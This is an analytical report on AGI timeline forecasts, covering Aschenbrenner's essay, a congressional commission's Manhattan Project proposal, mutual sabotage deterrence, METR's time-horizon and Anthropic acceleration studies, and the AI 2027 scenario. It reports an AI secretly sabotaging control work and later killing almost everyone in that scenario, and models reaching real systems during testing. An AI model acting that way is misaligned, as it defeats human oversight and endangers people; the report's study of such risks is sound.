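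In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that China could steal the American lead. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, so a thief who copies the file has the model. He worries even more about algorithmic secrets, which many employees carry in their heads. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a two-year lead is equivalent to having ten times as much computing power. He estimates that export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' computing costs only about threefold, so leaked algorithms could help those companies more than the controls hinder them. He predicted that "key AGI breakthroughs" would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

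The proposal depends on the claim that companies can't by themselves stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that similarly concludes this may be impossible without government help. *The Project*, the chapter on government control, predicts that a national effort will be under way by "late 26/27/28". Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud providers, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, with a few hundred researchers working at a secure site. He doesn't think this requires nationalisation.

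Aschenbrenner presents the government AGI project mainly as a prediction. He expects officials to do little at first, then panic, as they did over Covid in March 2020. The original Manhattan Project also began slowly. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941.

The argument requires several steps to all be true, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 24%: AGI arrives by about 2027, it leads to a rapid intelligence explosion, the explosion produces a decisive military advantage, and protecting that advantage requires a government project. A 24% chance easily justifies better locks, vetting and network security at AI companies, but it is a much weaker basis for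 merging them and spending trillions of dollars.

### The Commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal on 19 November 2024. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

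The Commission's definition of AGI has two parts: the system at least equals people in every kind of thinking, and it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that only matched people would meet the first part of this definition, but the second part describes superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected years of work, or at least one very eventful year, between the two.

Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest priority under the system that lets the government put defence orders ahead of commercial ones. Hyperdimensional explains that the rating would put the government first in the queue for chips, datacentre capacity and electrical transformers, but wouldn't allow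 it to seize a company's property. The recommendation includes no budget, deadline or forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The supporting chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), offers little evidence for a race to AGI. In its key findings, the Commission puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, and describes China's success in AI as mixed. It also warns that China is developing AI for unmanned vehicles, military decision-making and "cognitive warfare". More generally, it argues that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. This is a fair case for protecting an American lead, but it does not show that AGI is near, that China is racing towards it, or that a state programme would get there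 sooner than the companies.

Ball could find no mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project anywhere else in the roughly 800-page report, and suspected that some of its authors had inserted the recommendation to gauge reactions. The recommendation does not cite Aschenbrenner's 2027 date. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to run such an effort, mentions the essay and the recommendation together, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. The essay came out five months before the recommendation, but the timing is weak evidence that one led to the other.

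Two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). At the time, both parties wanted to outcompete China, and the new administration preferred minimal intervention in the industry. Congress did not set up the programme. The nearest federal effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives scientists AI tools and access to government data and supercomputers, but AGI is not its goal.

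The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since widened its focus. Its *Two Loops* (2026) keeps the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about how Chinese companies can use freely available models in factories, collect data there and build an advantage that limits on training chips may not prevent. A country could gain this advantage even if another reached AGI first.

### Sabotage and the risk of a race

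In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, criticized the Manhattan Project idea in a paper titled *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that the idea's supporters assume China would not intervene. It contends that China would have reason to stop an American project, because the United States might control its superintelligence and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone, including China.

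China would also have the means to sabotage an American project, according to the three authors. It could start by spying, then covertly corrupt training runs, then attack power supplies or cooling systems through their software and, as a last resort, bomb the datacentres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommend that the United States make use of it, including by preparing its own means of sabotage, making clear what would provoke an attack and keeping large datacentres away from cities. They also recommend tighter control of chips and model weights, and more domestic chip production.

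The first half of their argument is hard for Aschenbrenner's supporters to reject because it follows from his essay's account of security. If Chinese spies can copy a company's weights, they can probably also damage its training runs. A secure government site would make both harder, but it would take years to build and its purpose would be obvious.

The stability of the standoff is less certain. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate after an attack, whereas this kind works only if a state notices that its rival is close to superintelligence and acts before the rival gets there. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a year, the state may have little time to notice. Bombing a datacentre would also not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could too easily break out and race ahead, and the same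 problem weakens mutual sabotage.

Mitre's objection, that a Manhattan Project might spur China to race, does not depend on sabotage. Aschenbrenner answers that China will join the race anyway once the technology becomes impressive enough. But he also thinks the Chinese government has probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and a public American crash programme would strongly signal that importance.

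A race of that kind might also put the United States at a disadvantage, because a contest of national mobilisation would favour China's strength in building. Aschenbrenner expects American companies to lead in algorithms if they can keep their secrets, but thinks China is better at building. In a decade, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt datacentre in about six months if it chose to.

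### The essay's dates at the end of 2026

Some of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions can already be checked, and those about construction look the most accurate. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* predicts that the largest training cluster will draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 in 2028 and 100 in 2030, and that 100 gigawatts would be over a fifth of US electricity production. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected, partly from satellite images, that several AI datacentres would pass 1 gigawatt during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* counts more than 10 gigawatts of capacity that Microsoft has contracted, worth about $300 billion. That total covers many sites and customers, so it doesn't yet confirm the prediction of a single 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028, but it makes the scale seem more plausible.

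He also expected annual AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. At the start of that year, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone planned to spend around that much on capital projects, though not all of it on AI.

His revenue forecast was a little too fast even on its own assumptions. He assumed that AI revenue would double every six months from $10 billion a year in early 2025, and that a big technology company would reach $100 billion by mid-2026. But a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, which would put the milestone in autumn 2026. OpenAI, whose growth he was extrapolating, did not announce that it had reached $10 billion until June 2025. At the same growth rate, it would reach $100 billion in early 2027.

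Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models has been wrong, at least so far. He expected a few American companies to pull far ahead, with secrets worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, while anyone relying on published methods fell behind. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leaders. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a six-month lag amounts to about a factor of three. He made an exception in case the secrets leaked, which makes the prediction hard to refute, because a small gap could be due to either good Chinese research or successful espionage.

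The same difficulty affects his prediction of a major leak by June 2026, because a successful theft might never become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* considers it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American AI company, and War on the Rocks argues that they remain vulnerable because secure datacentres take years to build while models improve in months. Both describe the opportunity for theft more than they document the loss of a particular breakthrough.

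Aschenbrenner expected a national project by 2028, and there is little sign of it so far. He thought that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help bring the government in. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports several milder cases, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real computer systems during testing. The companies did not merge into a national project afterwards. Private investors still fund the work on self-improving AI, and have put hundreds of millions of dollars into one start-up, Recursive Superintelligence. According to Axios, AI companies and their backers are increasingly organising around the possibility that AI has begun to improve itself, which Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027.

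## METR's measurements of task length and of faster research at Anthropic

Aschenbrenner could estimate how much effective compute developers would have in 2027, but he had to guess how much an AI would need to do a researcher's job. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, avoids that guess by giving models technical tasks and comparing the results with how long the same tasks take people. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors searching METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading, and AI companies competing for the highest score. Several forecasts, including *AI 2027*, extrapolate from the same data.

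### From timed tasks to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (March 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon as a single scale for models from GPT-2 onwards. No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so they combined three sets of tasks (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). The first contains 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, contains tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The hardest set, RE-Bench, contains problems on which most experts can only "make progress" in eight hours.

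METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own test runs.
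2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR finds the 80% horizon on the same curve.

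One way to write the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures make *b* about 0.58, which implies a 90% horizon of about seven minutes.

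The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

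### Seven months or four

The horizon doubled about every seven months in the original data, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) introduced a revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old scores with the new ones. The resulting doubling time was 196 days, the same as before.

Growth has recently been faster than that long-run average. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. After that, companies could not keep increasing the computing used for reinforcement learning faster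 than their total computing budgets.

Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability, including METR's, sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. The faster trend may therefore apply only to the kinds of work that companies train for.

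Others expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should need little more to do so over several months. But METR found that an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve with a shrinking doubling time.

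### Extrapolating to a working month

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have to grow by a factor of 35 to reach that length, which is about 5.1 doublings. This would take 36 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 20 months if it doubles every four.

METR's most recent measurement, added in May 2026, is of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned at the time that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* puts the best model of April 2026 at 17 hours and says that the benchmark then "ran out". The table uses 16 hours, the top of the range METR trusts. Its four-hour figure for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon comes from Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

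| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at seven months per doubling | Date at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025, 50% success | 4 h 49 min | 5.1 | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026, 50% success | 16 h | 3.4 | Spring 2028 | May 2027 |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025, 80% success | 27 min | 8.5 | Late 2030 | Autumn 2028 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026, 80% success | 4 h | 5.4 | Mid-2029 | January 2028 |

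The newer measurement brings the slow 50% date forward by about eight months and the fast one by two or three. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the newer dates by eight to fourteen months. The gap between the task lengths at the two success rates was much narrower for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.5, where it had been very wide.

Noise in the measurements matters almost as much as the choice of doubling time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, uncertainty about one model's present ability moves the forecast by 15 months.

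Some analysts estimate longer horizons from other tests. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos Preview's score on a general capability index into a horizon of 87 hours. This was less than one doubling short of a working month, so even at the slow rate the milestone should have arrived by about the end of October 2026. One Useful Thing mentions studies that suggest horizons of 17 weeks or more. METR's test made the working-month milestone well known, but its tasks are too short to confirm or refute either estimate, so officials can't use it to find out whether AI has already passed that milestone.

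### What a month-long horizon would leave out

METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The professionals METR timed were new to each task, like recent hires, so someone who already knew the project would often be much faster. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

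Automatic scoring can considerably affect results. In a March 2026 test from METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Few of METR's tasks penalise a mistake heavily or limit resources, and none requires working with other agents. Witkin also objects that the human completion times came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that 50% success is a low standard when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability.

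These criticisms affect a forecast in different ways. If METR's professionals were too slow by the same factor on every task, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. A tenfold error would delay the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months. An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the forecast more, because it would also make the trend look faster than it is. The unpunished mistakes Witkin describes could cause this kind of error, since an early mistake has more time to cause trouble in a longer project.

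In July 2026 METR tried a different measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent an estimated $2,500 or so for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 a run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. Further gains were hard to find because people had already improved the starting program more than 70 times, and stronger models have since appeared. Even so, models that did well on tasks lasting many hours added little to a real research problem.

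### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An AI company could measure AI's effect on its research more directly by checking whether its models are improving faster than before. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which does this using Anthropic's private data. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The material it received included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews, according to METR's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

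METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

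The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the scores. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. On that estimate, if the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate.

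Humans still led the research. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them, though METR saw some signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Rodriguez reports Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. One researcher described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

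Employees' own estimates were much higher than METR's. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. A spring survey of technical workers gave METR further reason to distrust such estimates (METR 2026). The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew of past studies in which people had overestimated their gains, reported the smallest change.

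In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output at Anthropic, which had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. In a common textbook model of production, the overall gain is eight raised to the power of coding's share in research, so output doubles if that share is one third and rises less if it is smaller. The argument also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his argument.

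#### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might stop the acceleration. METR did not expect shortages of data, computing power or ideas to be a major obstacle in the next 12 months. But it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more detail.

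Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but Anthropic could still show the full report to a government in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand it.

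The philosopher Toby Ord makes the best-known objection to the public part of the evidence. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. If the line through the scores allows for that jump, progress since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic had left in. He may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can use the hidden evidence to decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

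METR acknowledges that Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's figures support a similar conclusion. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the same index. Epoch AI's figure for the leading public models since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI was only about 17% faster, although its researchers also used AI heavily. However, the two periods overlap, so this comparison understates any acceleration.

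There is good evidence that Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, because even Ord's version shows faster improvement. It is much less certain how much of the change is due to AI. The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said the report substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years.

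It also exposed a weakness in company reporting. Anthropic had promised much stronger security and monitoring by the time it reached a threshold, the point at which AI would let it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two; METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. By November, Anthropic had acknowledged in the filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

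### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later that month OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki gives the loss on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

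OpenAI's plot shows the loss falling much faster in 2026 than before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Pachocki expects the fall to slow eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly, but thinks smaller reductions will then bring larger gains in ability.

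AI kept improving before 2026, even while the loss was flat. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering, which the loss does not measure. Over about the same years, the best 50% time horizon rose from four minutes to nearly five hours, or about six doublings. The loss therefore exaggerates how abruptly overall progress sped up in 2026.

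Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on. Another concern is that GPT-4o and later models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. That change dates from 2024, so it can't by itself explain a fall that began in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the fall look sharper than it was.

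OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. For its newest models, however, it reports "meaningful design contributions" from AI. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. The loss data are good evidence that progress accelerated at a second company, but weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

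### Naam's objection and the record of real work

In an article also from November 2026, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a company's everyday research. His evidence comes mainly from *Research acceleration* (2026), in which OpenAI estimates how often agents completed the tasks its researchers actually gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

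Naam calculates from these data that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give nine minutes. Estimates of METR's time horizons based on capability scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted.

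METR's curve allows a rough check from OpenAI's four percentages. It implies that the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), shrink by a constant factor each time the task doubles in length. Taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, that factor was 0.50 in March and 0.63 in October. Following each curve back to shorter tasks gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
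|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures are especially shaky, though they agree well with Naam's. At 80% success, the length of task that agents can complete is growing far more slowly in real work than on the benchmark, but at 50% its doubling time is within the range of METR's trends. If both rates continued, agents would complete tasks that take a person a working month with 50% success around mid-2029, and with 80% success only around 2041.

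METR's published account of its method already explains part of the gap. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, and the professionals it timed lacked the background knowledge of someone doing the job. By Naam's account, METR estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take METR's professionals more than two and a half hours. Adjusting for a tenfold difference reduces Naam's factor of 33 to about three, or less than two doublings. The adjustment explains much of the difference in level but not the slow growth at 80%.

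OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures exaggerate the progress if researchers handed over more of what agents do well, and understate it if they became more ambitious within each range of task lengths. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work, so a shift in the mix of tasks could change the average without any change in the models. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

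Agents also don't need to be reliable to make research faster. A researcher can run several at once and keep only what works, as Anthropic's staff described. In separate questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the researchers found the agents useful for more than 16-minute jobs.

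Humans still do most of the thinking about what to try. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data up to August, agents contributed to every stage of research but still rarely did high-level planning. According to iXBT, specialists in post-training and safety said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with an agent.

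Naam's figures are therefore the better guide to when a company could leave long projects to AI without close supervision, as an Automated Coder would require. They are a poor guide to when AI begins to speed up research, since at Anthropic that seems to have happened while people still supervised nearly everything. They are also a poor guide to when an AI could help an attacker find holes in an enemy's computer defences, which is Mitre's example. An attacker who can try many times and recognise a success needs much less than 80% reliability, so a defender who waits for the 80% horizon to reach a month would probably prepare too late.

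## AI 2027: the scenario, its model and how its predictions held up

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, with their model and other research as supplements. It is the best-known forecast to use METR's time horizons, although they chose its date before they had seen METR's graph. When they began work, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, based on how much he expected companies to gain from training AI agents and on a crude early version of the model.

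Lifland says in a podcast interview, Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to how the US military simulates a war over Taiwan, and present it as a prediction, not a recommendation.

### The story

The scenario follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In 2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable, except in coding, where they begin to change how programmers work. OpenBrain concentrates on models that help with AI research, because a company that automates its own research should improve faster than its rivals. "AI 2027" expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

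| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Much routine coding, under careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Research engineering almost as well as the top experts |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | All coding, as a superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most of the research, with a few people still adding ideas |
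| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | AI research better than any human |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or about five times. With Agent-3, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples at first because computing power for experiments is in short supply.

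In AI 2027, China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026 and begins gathering its best researchers around DeepCent, at a site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to American officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but too late to stop Chinese spies from using an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

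By August, officials have drawn up plans to take rival companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, and have asked the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese datacentres. Aschenbrenner expected a national project with its own secure site, but in *AI 2027* the government takes control gradually, through contracts, clearances and emergency powers, while the company keeps running the research.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging work meant to keep AI under control. DeepCent is only two months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if OpenBrain pauses. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and its successors eventually kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to a model whose reasoning people can follow, and humans stay in control. The race ending was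 written first, and the slowdown ending was added to depict a more hopeful outcome as well.

AI 2027 expresses much more confidence in its forecasts through the end of 2026, which mostly extend existing trends, than in its later ones. For 2027, it says AI might progress up to about five times faster or slower than in the scenario.

### Kokotajlo's record

Many readers took the scenario seriously because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that Kokotajlo had posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues say it correctly predicted that models would reason in written steps, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each question, that there would be sweeping controls on AI chip exports, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. They acknowledge that he also "got many things wrong". For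 example, AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

These predictions were specific, and the one about export controls required some political judgement as well as technical knowledge. But the team chose which successes to list, so the list doesn't show how often the forecast was right. Kokotajlo had also meant to continue the 2021 forecast as far as AGI but, as he later put it, "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. His record is therefore evidence that he is good at predicting a few years of AI trends, but it hardly tests his views on what happens once AI does the research.

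The scenario had other credentials. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland was first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. The team had run about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, recommended the scenario while noting that nobody can know the future. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

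### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement on timelines gives two methods for estimating when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon, which the forecasters put at 15 minutes in early 2025. They assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months, and each chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, while Lifland chose ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects.

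They also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. In total, *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Starting from 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach Jurkovic's threshold and about 16.3 to reach Lifland's, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. The dates below are counted from April 2025.

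| Growth of the time horizon | Jurkovic's threshold, 1.5 working months | Lifland's threshold, 10 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months, METR's long-run rate | Early 2031 | Late 2034 |
| Doubles every 4.5 months | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | September 2027 | May 2028 |

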